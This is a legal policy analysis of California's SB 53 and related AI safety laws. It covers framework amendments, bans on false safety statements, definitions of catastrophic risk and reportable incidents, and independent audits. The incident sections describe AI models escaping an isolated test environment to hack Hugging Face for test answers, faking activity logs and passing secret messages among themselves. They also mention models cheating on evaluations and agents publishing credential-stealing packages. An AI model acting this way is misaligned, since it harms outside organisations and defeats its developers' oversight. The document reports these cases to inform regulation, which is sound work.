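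The main reply is that frameworks have to change as companies learn. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and had to rewrite several thresholds within months because readers could take them in ways it had not intended. When OpenAI wrote its older framework, it did not anticipate how much monitoring its models would need during training. Williams and Freund agree that the industry should not settle too early on one approach.

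This is a strong argument for letting companies strengthen their frameworks quickly. It also justifies some changes that look like weakening, such as retiring a test that every new model passes or replacing a filter that no longer works. It offers much less support for weakening a safeguard two days before releasing a model that needs it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, recommends learning from experience and "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". A legislature could accept that principle and still make rules harder to loosen than to tighten.

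### Ways to limit amendments

The mildest remedy is to require advance notice. If a weaker framework took effect only 30 days after publication, the company in the March example could not release its model without the filter until 31 March. Employees, journalists and the Attorney General would have a month to object. The wait should not apply to stronger safeguards, since OpenAI needed to tighten its security as soon as it found that Astra might be at the Critical level. The penalty would also have to rise, because a company could choose to pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million and skip the wait.

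A legislature could also freeze the text for each model once testing starts. The provision could read, "A developer shall apply to each frontier model the framework in force when it began evaluating that model, but may adopt more protective measures at any time." In the March example, the old promise of a filter would still apply to the model in testing, and the new text would apply only to later models. The company would have to write its framework before it knew the test results, so it would have less chance to tailor the text to a model it wanted to release.

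The difficulty with a freeze is deciding what counts as the same model. Companies routinely build new versions from old ones, and could avoid the freeze by calling the version they release a new model. A statute could treat every version built from the tested model as the same model, but a company that updates one model for years might then be bound by a very old framework. The company would need a way to replace an outdated safeguard by showing that the new one protects at least as well.

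A stricter rule would ban companies from weakening safeguards without good cause. The US Clean Water Act has a similar "anti-backsliding" rule. A factory's renewed permit generally cannot allow more pollution than its last one, except for reasons such as important new information or major changes to the plant. An AI law could similarly let a company weaken a safeguard if new evidence shows that the safeguard is useless or that a danger is smaller than the company had thought.

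The hardest question would be whether a rival's conduct counts as good cause. If it does, Company A can drop a safeguard because Company B has none, and Company C can then cite both. If it doesn't, careful companies may lose customers to developers the law doesn't cover. A reasonable compromise would be not to count the conduct of rivals the law does cover, since the legislature can regulate them directly.

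The ban would also have to cover promises about future models. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it didn't lower any of its existing safeguards, so a rule that protected only those safeguards would have allowed the whole rewrite.

Requiring a regulator to approve each weaker version of a framework would give an independent expert the final decision. But it requires an agency with enough skilled staff, which California does not have. It could also be too slow. Anthropic issued each of versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its scaling policy 27 to 43 days after the previous one. A regulator that took 60 days to review each version would still have been reviewing one when the next arrived. Reviewing only changes that might weaken protection would reduce the workload, but someone would first have to identify those changes. A company might also cite the approval in its defence if the weaker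 safeguard later failed.

Each of these limits makes promises harder to withdraw, which gives companies another reason not to make them. A minimum standard that no amendment can weaken could reduce that problem, depending on who sets it. If each company's current framework became its own minimum, the companies that had promised most would face the strictest rules, and a new company could start with almost no obligations. A minimum set by government would apply equally to all companies, and they could not lower it by rewriting their frameworks.

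## False or misleading statements about safety

A company whose safety framework promises almost nothing can still break the law by lying about its practices. SB 53 bans certain false statements about safety, and older laws against deceiving customers and investors prohibit some of the same statements. These laws punish a company for misdescribing its safety practices, however good or bad those practices are, so a developer that truthfully says it has no biology filter does not break them.

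### SB 53's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 contains two prohibitions. The first bars all frontier developers, regardless of revenue, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The second bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they are implementing or following their frameworks. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue is bound by the first prohibition but faces no fine under SB 53 for violating it.

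The ban could apply to a blog post, an interview or a sales presentation, because it is not limited to the documents that SB 53 requires. The first prohibition is limited to the subject of "catastrophic risk", which is narrowly defined, so it would not cover a false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health.

The first prohibition also applies to claims about voluntary documents that the framework duty probably does not cover, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If either company announced that it had followed its voluntary policy on biological weapons when it had not, it would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

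A true statement can be misleading if it leaves out something important. A developer might say that outside experts had tested its model for weapons-related abilities, without adding that they found such abilities. Complete silence is harder to punish, because the ban applies only to statements. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that the main securities fraud rule likewise covers half-truths but not pure omissions. SB 53 partly closes this gap by making large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

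The statute does not define "material" here either. Whether a statement is material may depend on whether it has to affect the decisions of investors, customers or somebody else. A false score on a virology test might not change anyone's decision to buy a chatbot subscription, but it could matter a great deal to a health official. Because SB 53 is meant to inform the government and the public, a court should probably consider the statement's importance to the official.

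### The exception for honest and reasonable mistakes

The ban exempts a statement if the speaker believed it honestly and it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions have to be met. Suppose a company says that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, when the true figure is 80%:

- If a hidden software fault had inflated the result, and careful staff would have missed it too, the exception probably applies.
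- If the staff sincerely believed the figure but had never run the test, they acted in good faith but not reasonably, so the company is liable.
- If the company's leaders knew the true figure, they did not act in good faith, so the company is liable.

California courts usually make the party relying on an exception prove that it applies, so the company would probably have to prove both conditions.

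SB 53 gained the exception after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had approved an earlier version by 10 votes to 0. The exception was in the bill by the committee's hearing on 11 September 2025, and the committee's analysis lists it among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Business groups still complained that the bill's fines could punish "good-faith developers for technical mistakes".

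There is a good case for the exception, since estimates of what a model can do are uncertain and often wrong. Without it, a company might avoid publishing any estimate. But a company can often find an expert to call its statement reasonable, especially when the science is unsettled.

OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the February 2026 framework dispute, shows how the exception might work. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Even if a court later rejected its reading of the framework, OpenAI could argue that its view was honest and reasonable. It had also disclosed the ambiguous wording and its lack of robust tests for autonomy. Those admissions would help the state prove that OpenAI broke its framework but make it harder to prove that OpenAI misled anyone.

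Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the ban on false or misleading statements gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. One commenter replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and that the penalty does more good than harm if the law also forces them to say something detailed. Whether the law does so depends on how much detail California requires in the reports.

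Proving that a statement was false usually takes internal records. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can report materially false statements about a framework as violations. A company that redacts a published document must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so a prosecutor could later compare the two versions.

### Deceiving customers and investors

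General laws against deception apply to AI companies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "deceptive" business practices. The FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices, but not that the company meant to mislead them. In 2016, for example, the dental software company Henry Schein paid $250,000 to settle FTC charges that it had advertised "industry-standard encryption" but used a weaker method.

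An order against deception is also easier to write than an order to be safe. An order barring a company from claiming that it encrypts its model weights unless it does would avoid the vagueness that led a court to vacate the FTC's order against LabMD.

State consumer laws are similar, and some apply to much more than advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California activist sued Nike over press releases and letters that defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements could be commercial speech, because Nike made factual claims about its own operations to promote its sales. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were false. A state could also argue that a safety framework is commercial speech when a company shows it to business customers.

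Rule 10b-5, the main securities law rule protecting investors from fraud, applies to false statements in any format, including a company website, if they are connected with the purchase or sale of securities. It requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A stricter rule applies to registration statements, which companies file to sell shares to the public. A company can be liable for a material error in its registration statement even if the error was honest. Anthropic filed a registration statement for its stock market launch in 2026, so its descriptions of its safety practices there carry more legal risk than the same words in a blog post.

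| Law | Who can sue | Whose decisions matter | Does an honest mistake count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Not specified | Only if it was unreasonable |
| FTC Act | The FTC | Consumers | Yes |
| State consumer laws | State attorneys general, and often customers | Consumers | Usually |
| Rule 10b-5 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Investors | No, unless the speaker was reckless |

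SB 53 is most useful for statements that matter mainly to people who neither use the product nor invest in the company, such as possible victims of a biological attack.

### Checkable claims and general praise

Courts distinguish between factual claims and "puffery", general praise that no reasonable person would rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer after federal officials found serious failures in its Medicare business and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Cigna had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules, and its code of ethics praised integrity. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the investors, calling the code of ethics "a textbook example of puffery" and finding the statement about policies too generic to rely on.

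The court contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. Jinkosolar had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and its 24-hour environmental teams, but not that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. In 2014 the same court let the case against Jinkosolar go ahead because such specific descriptions could reassure an investor.

The court in the SolarWinds case applied the distinction to computer security. Russian hackers had broken into the company's software and used it to reach its customers, including US government agencies. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, partly over a "Security Statement" on the company's website. In it, SolarWinds said that it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required. According to the SEC, internal records showed weak passwords and widespread administrator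 access.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including claims based on blog posts, podcasts and press releases, which he considered puffery. He allowed the fraud claims over the company's Security Statement to continue because investors could read it, even though SolarWinds had written it for customers. The ruling helps show which statements can support a lawsuit, but no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent, because the SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again.

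Applied to current frameworks, the distinction separates three statements fairly well:

1. **OpenAI's legal framework lists encryption of model weights in storage and in transit.** This is close to SolarWinds' claim about passwords. An inspector could check it, and a state could prove it false by finding unencrypted weights.
2. **Anthropic's scaling policy promises protections at least as strong as today's on models that can help make known chemical or biological weapons.** This is a promise about the future, so it was false when made only if Anthropic did not intend to keep it. A later announcement that Anthropic had kept the promise would be a factual claim. A state could test that claim by comparing the old and new protections, although experts might disagree about which were stronger.
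3. **OpenAI commits to keeping its legal framework "state-of-the-art".** This is closest to Cigna's general statements. It might still mislead if OpenAI repeated it while its own staff were warning that the framework lacked measures its competitors had adopted.

An opinion can also be misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that "we believe" does not protect a speaker who does not hold the belief, or who leaves out facts that seriously undermine it. If a developer says it considers a model's remaining risk "acceptable" but hides that its safety advisers unanimously disagreed, it may have misled people even though nobody can measure "acceptable". A state may therefore find it easier to prove that a company misreported its judgment than that the judgment was wrong.

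The puffery rule gives companies another reason to write vaguely. A company that says it takes "appropriate" precautions is safer from a fraud claim than one that lists its precautions. Voluntary disclosure alone is therefore unlikely to produce many statements that a court can test, which makes the specific results that SB 53 requires in each model report more important.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

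On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the July breach in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. They said that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, and mentioned consumer protection and data privacy in general terms, but did not name a statute or identify a false statement (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They mainly argued that OpenAI was dangerously careless because it failed to check that its test environment was isolated and ignored earlier warnings.

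The letter asks OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it can show it runs them safely. It also tells the company to preserve eleven categories of records, including its public statements about the breach and any internal complaints about safeguards. Those records could support a deception case if they showed that OpenAI's public statements were contradicted by what it knew internally. California did not sign the letter, which does not mention SB 53.

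Six of the fifteen states, along with Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026), Arkansas's complaint alleges that OpenAI deceived users by telling them ChatGPT was safe while knowing that the chatbot had encouraged self-harm, fed delusions and helped people plan violence. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has age-specific protections.

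The Arkansas suit also cites the July breach, and it demands far more than corrected advertisements. It asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. A judge may well question how those demands relate to a claim that OpenAI misled people about a chatbot. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, so companies have good reason to take state consumer claims seriously.

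Florida, which also signed the August letter, had already sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" was part of a deceptive marketing campaign. By itself, that phrase looks like puffery. The state has a better argument about OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and about advertisements that showed it handling health questions without warning that it makes mistakes.

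### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

On the day the eight states sued, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the agency asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Axios). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

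The FTC has said only that it is looking into potential consumer protection violations and declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it may pursue a deception case by comparing what Anthropic and OpenAI said with what they did. Its request for records on safeguards would also fit a case that their practices were "unfair", the theory it used against LabMD. The agency has not publicly named a statement it considers false or accused either company of breaking the law.

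In an earlier demand to OpenAI, in 2023, the FTC was more explicit about deception. It asked for all advertisements and public statements about what OpenAI's products could do, and for everything the company had told people about the products' risks (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*). No public case appears to have come from the demand.

### Frameworks as evidence of negligence

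A framework can also matter in a lawsuit that doesn't accuse the company of lying. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. American courts consider what a reasonable company would have done, and a published standard helps to show this. If a developer ignored a well-known recommendation in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, an injured person could cite the guide as evidence of carelessness. The same reasoning would apply to safeguards that rival developers describe in their frameworks.

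A voluntary standard is only evidence of what reasonable care required, and a jury can decide that it required more or less, so "legal force" is too strong a term. The main American precedent that Kierans and colleagues cite, a 1932 tugboat case, shows that following common practice is not a complete defence, but it does not make voluntary standards binding.

Many courts also let juries hear that a company broke its own internal policy, but do not treat the breach as proof of negligence. A safety framework may be more useful for proving that the company foresaw a danger. If a developer's framework discusses at length how models might escape their test environments, the developer would have difficulty arguing that such an escape was unforeseeable.

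An injured person still has to prove that the carelessness caused the harm, which can be difficult when an attacker has used several tools. Negligence law usually applies only after somebody has been hurt. Kierans and colleagues think careful developers should still welcome better documentation, because showing that they took proper precautions can reduce their liability. Florida's suit may test some of these questions, since its ten counts include negligence and gross negligence as well as deceptive practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

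### The free-speech limit

The First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak. A state can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products, but requiring a business to give its opinion on a disputed subject is much harder to justify.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they handled such content. The Ninth Circuit found that the reports, which California had defended as a transparency measure, would make companies express views on controversial political questions, so the law had to pass the strictest constitutional test. The court found that the law would probably fail that test and ordered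 the trial court to block those requirements while the case continued. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

A developer could make a similar argument against SB 53. The law requires developers to describe how they identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and some people in the industry dispute whether AI poses such risks. California could answer that a developer is describing its own product and procedures, and that SB 53 lets it choose the thresholds. That answer is probably strongest for test results, which are facts about a model, and weaker for a company's general account of how it approaches catastrophic risk.

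The ban on false statements raises a different free-speech problem. The government can ban false commercial claims, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protects some lies outside commerce. A chief executive who wrote in a newspaper that AI could never cause a catastrophe might claim that protection. SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable opinions, which the legislature added to satisfy businesses, reduces this problem and may help the ban survive in court.

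As of early December 2026, no free-speech challenge to SB 53, or to the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027, appears to have reached a court. The opponents also did not raise the issue in their letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis. The closest case is xAI's challenge to California's separate law on disclosing training data. xAI has appealed that case to the Ninth Circuit, the court that ruled for X.

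## Definitions of catastrophic harm and reportable incidents

The term "catastrophic risk" limits most of SB 53's duties, including the framework, the main ban on false statements, and the summaries about internal use of models that a large developer sends to the state, normally every three months. The definition of a "critical safety incident" determines which events a developer must report. California officials said the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the law's threshold for a report.

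### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

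- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The casualty figure is easy to apply after a disaster, but a developer has to apply the definition beforehand. The law doesn't specify how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material". The figure was negotiated. In July 2025 the bill still required more than 100 deaths, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

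Several serious events would probably fall outside the definition:

- **Hackers use a model to cause $2 billion in damage.** The law covers help with CBRN weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only if no human meaningfully supervises the model. At a legislative hearing in August 2026, Anthropic's Kyla Guru described a Chinese state-sponsored group whose campaign against about 30 organisations relied on AI for 80 to 90% of the work (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026)). A developer could argue that the people who ran such a campaign were supervising it.
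- **A model that runs a power grid makes a mistake, and 60 people die.** The mistake is not a cyberattack or murder, and the model did not evade anyone's control. Manslaughter is not on the list.
- **A model steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies.** The total is $2 billion, but a court might count 1,000 incidents.

The law also excludes risks from information that the public can already get in a "substantially similar form", unless the only other source is another foundation model. This wording avoids the moving baseline described earlier, because a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to a rival's chatbot. Experts could still disagree about whether a clear set of instructions is "substantially similar" to facts scattered across 30 scientific papers.

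### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from the disaster, which presumably means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
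| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Earlier versions of the bill covered more incidents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one change made to meet opponents' concerns limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm." A developer that discovers a foreign government has copied its model's weights therefore does not have to report the theft until somebody is hurt. Even then, it may be hard to show that the stolen copy contributed to the injury.

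A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it does not cover a theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone.

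The reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. SB 53 does not let the office demand a follow-up report, as LawAI points out in recommendations published alongside its paper *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an environment with no access to the open internet. The models escaped through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later.

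Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so three of the four categories plainly did not apply, leaving only deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for LawAI, found each part of that category uncertain. The state would have to establish every part listed in the table, which adds evidence that came out later.

| Element | Evidence that it was met | Evidence against |
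|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public in July, took part | Public data does not show how much computing power OpenAI used to train the internal model that did most of the hacking |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Some agents faked parts of their activity logs | Exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deception |
| To subvert controls or monitoring | The models got around their isolation, and false logs could mislead monitors | The faked logs may have played little part in the escape |
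| Outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" | OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception | OpenAI had told the models to hack and had removed their usual safeguards |
| Shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The models carried out a cyberattack that nobody directed and evaded OpenAI's control, both of which are on the law's list | The damage was far below the law's thresholds |

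The law excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to produce "this behavior", meaning the deception. A test that tempts a model to lie to its developer would be exempt, but a hacking test in which the model unexpectedly lies would not be. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The evidence of deception also became stronger. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, an outside investigation by the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked some of their logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

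The last element is therefore the main obstacle. The law sets no baseline for "increased" risk and no threshold for "materially". A prosecutor could argue that the models had shown two of the listed kinds of conduct and lacked only a more damaging target. OpenAI could answer that breaking into one company to cheat on a test is far from causing a billion-dollar disaster. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can settle such a question without the information a report is supposed to provide.

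California's officials did not go through these elements in public. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, responded with a list of thresholds for computing power, money and casualties, and neither of them mentioned deception (CalMatters). The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Bauer-Kahan thought the state would probably learn more from OpenAI's voluntary account than from an SB 53 report. California's Attorney General has since announced an investigation.

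### Wiener's view and OpenAI's proposal

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He is probably right. SB 1047 would have made developers report every "artificial intelligence safety incident", according to LegiPlex, a legislative database. Its definition included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and it did not require injury or deception. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about scale.

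On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it described as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and put that organisation's confidential information at risk (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

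This trigger would cover the Hugging Face intrusion without anyone having to settle whether it involved deception or catastrophe. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, and the trigger would also address that delay, which reporting rules can't solve alone. But the published wording requires a threat to confidential information, so it would miss a model that broke into a hospital's network and only shut it down. It also addresses monitoring without saying that a company must report what it finds.

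OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, suggested that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he added that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A legislature could limit that effect by keeping SB 53's revenue threshold for the monitoring duty.

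### The EU's "serious incident"

OpenAI did report the intrusion to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is "serious", and therefore reportable, if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

1. death or serious harm to a person's health
2. serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
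4. serious harm to property or the environment

The threshold for harm is much lower than California's, since one death is enough. But LawAI explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The Hugging Face case could plausibly count only as harm to property, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

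The Commission has tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines say that serious incidents include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, and the Code of Practice uses similar wording, but neither binds a court. The Commission's more detailed draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't help because, according to the law firm Freshfields, it covers only high-risk systems.

The Act may also apply only to models that a company has placed on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model, but GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, during the incident, which made it easier to argue that the Act required a report. That argument would be harder to make for an intrusion by internal models alone. The Act's introductory text supports a broad reading, since it refers to a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model" (SpringLex (2024)), but such text guides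 interpretation and does not create duties.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that the uncertainty matters. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the Hugging Face case would raise the same doubts there. New York's 2025 bill had covered hacks of a company's model that created only a potential for serious harm (San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). New York will require reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, but only for events that meet the definition the states share.

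The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring a report within 72 hours of any unauthorised access to model weights or any loss of control, even if nobody was harmed. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post from the Canary Institute, says this would cover every model that breaks out of its test environment.

### Near misses and minor events

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, partly because people who promptly report their own can usually avoid discipline. Near-miss reports would be similarly useful for AI, because if developers report only disasters, the government will mostly learn things the news would have covered anyway.

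Important reports could get lost among trivial ones. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt were reportable, the Office of Emergency Services would have to read them all, because SB 53 requires it to review each report from a developer. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information as one of the choices California still has to make.

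The number of reports an agency receives depends mostly on which events trigger the duty to report. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. A rule that required reporting only actual intrusions would have produced three reports from those logs, which any agency could handle.

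A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company that monitors its models closely will find more to report. LawAI therefore recommends a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. It also wants developers to report near misses that they consider important to public safety. This would cover events that drafters had not foreseen, but the state would struggle to prove that a company had considered an unreported event important. A better rule for near misses might require each developer to count defined events, such as escapes from isolation, and report the totals every three months with a short description of the worst.

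### A sample definition

Governor Newsom has ordered a state agency to recommend a definition that covers incidents like this one, according to LawAI. One possible version is:

"A frontier developer must report, within 72 hours of discovery, any event in which one of its foundation models gains access to another person's computer system without that person's permission. The duty applies even if no one is harmed and even if the developer was testing the model. It does not apply if a customer deliberately used the model to gain that access."

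The Hugging Face intrusion easily meets the definition, and the state would not have to prove deception, increased risk or the amount of computing power used in training. The definition also covers Anthropic's three cases, which a rule about escapes would not cover because the models had not broken out of anything. A testing contractor had left the internet connection open. At least one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have applied to it.

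METR's report on cheating describes a trivial case in which a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. The developer would not have to report this, because the model did not enter anyone else's system. The developer also would not have to report a model that used an open connection to download a public file, though that escape would belong in the quarterly count.

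The definition would still cover some minor events, such as a model that guesses the password to a student's hobby website and does nothing there. That seems acceptable when a report takes a few paragraphs, because the same behaviour could do serious damage on a hospital's network. The exception for customers excludes ordinary criminal misuse, which could otherwise produce many reports. Theft of model weights would need a separate clause.

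## Independent audits in place of self-assessment

Under SB 53, nearly all the evidence that a developer followed its framework comes from the developer. An audit would give the state a second source of evidence, but its value would depend first on the question the auditor has to answer.

### Following the framework and having a good one

A conformity audit checks whether a company followed its framework, while an adequacy audit checks whether the framework is enough to keep risk acceptable.

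Suppose Company A promises a filter that blocks at least 60% of attempts to get weapons advice from its model, and the filter blocks 64%. A conformity auditor reruns the company's test, gets the same result and passes the company. An adequacy auditor asks what an attacker could do with the other 36%. If each attempt has an independent 36% chance of success, someone who tries three times has a 74% chance of getting through at least once, so the adequacy auditor fails the framework.

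Company B promises to block 99% of attempts but blocks 97%. It fails its conformity audit, although its filter lets through only a twelfth as many attempts as Company A's. A law that required only conformity audits would therefore identify the safer company as the violator.

Conformity audits are easier to require than adequacy audits, because the company has already written the text that the auditor applies. An adequacy auditor needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and neither the company frameworks nor the state laws specify that. Financial auditors don't have this problem, because they check a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. Without similar rules for AI safety, an adequacy audit is an expert's opinion, and a company that dislikes it can look for another expert.

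A conformity audit also needs clearly worded requirements. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide whether OpenAI's misalignment safeguards applied to a model without long-range autonomy, which is the question OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about.

### The audit clause that California dropped

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added annual outside audits to SB 53 to assess whether large developers complied with their own safety protocols. It delayed the start until 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow. According to the committee's later analysis (2026), auditors would have had access to any materials they reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would have received the results.

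The enacted law instead requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and summarise how far they were involved with each new model. The July draft would also have required developers to disclose how long outsiders had access to a model before its release and any limits on what they could reveal. The enacted law omits these details too, although they would have helped readers judge an outside test.

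California legislators also removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health-care AI. By July 2026, the state had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

### What Illinois requires

Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 that same month. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as broadly similar to the California and New York laws except for the audits. These start in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The table compares it with two laws that California enacted in September 2026. The Illinois details come mainly from the engrossed bill, which predates final passage.

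| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer; pay can't depend on the result | Left to the parties; pay must be at market rates and can't depend on the result | Left to the parties; auditors may accept reasonable pay |
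| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | None guaranteed | None guaranteed, but the auditor must report important gaps |
| Standard | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | Methods that the assessor proposes when it applies to the state | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The state's criteria for assessors; no duty to publish results | Details of registered auditors; the report goes to the audited company |
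| After a bad report | No automatic penalty, but the Attorney General can sue over the violation | No automatic penalty | None for the company; an auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration |

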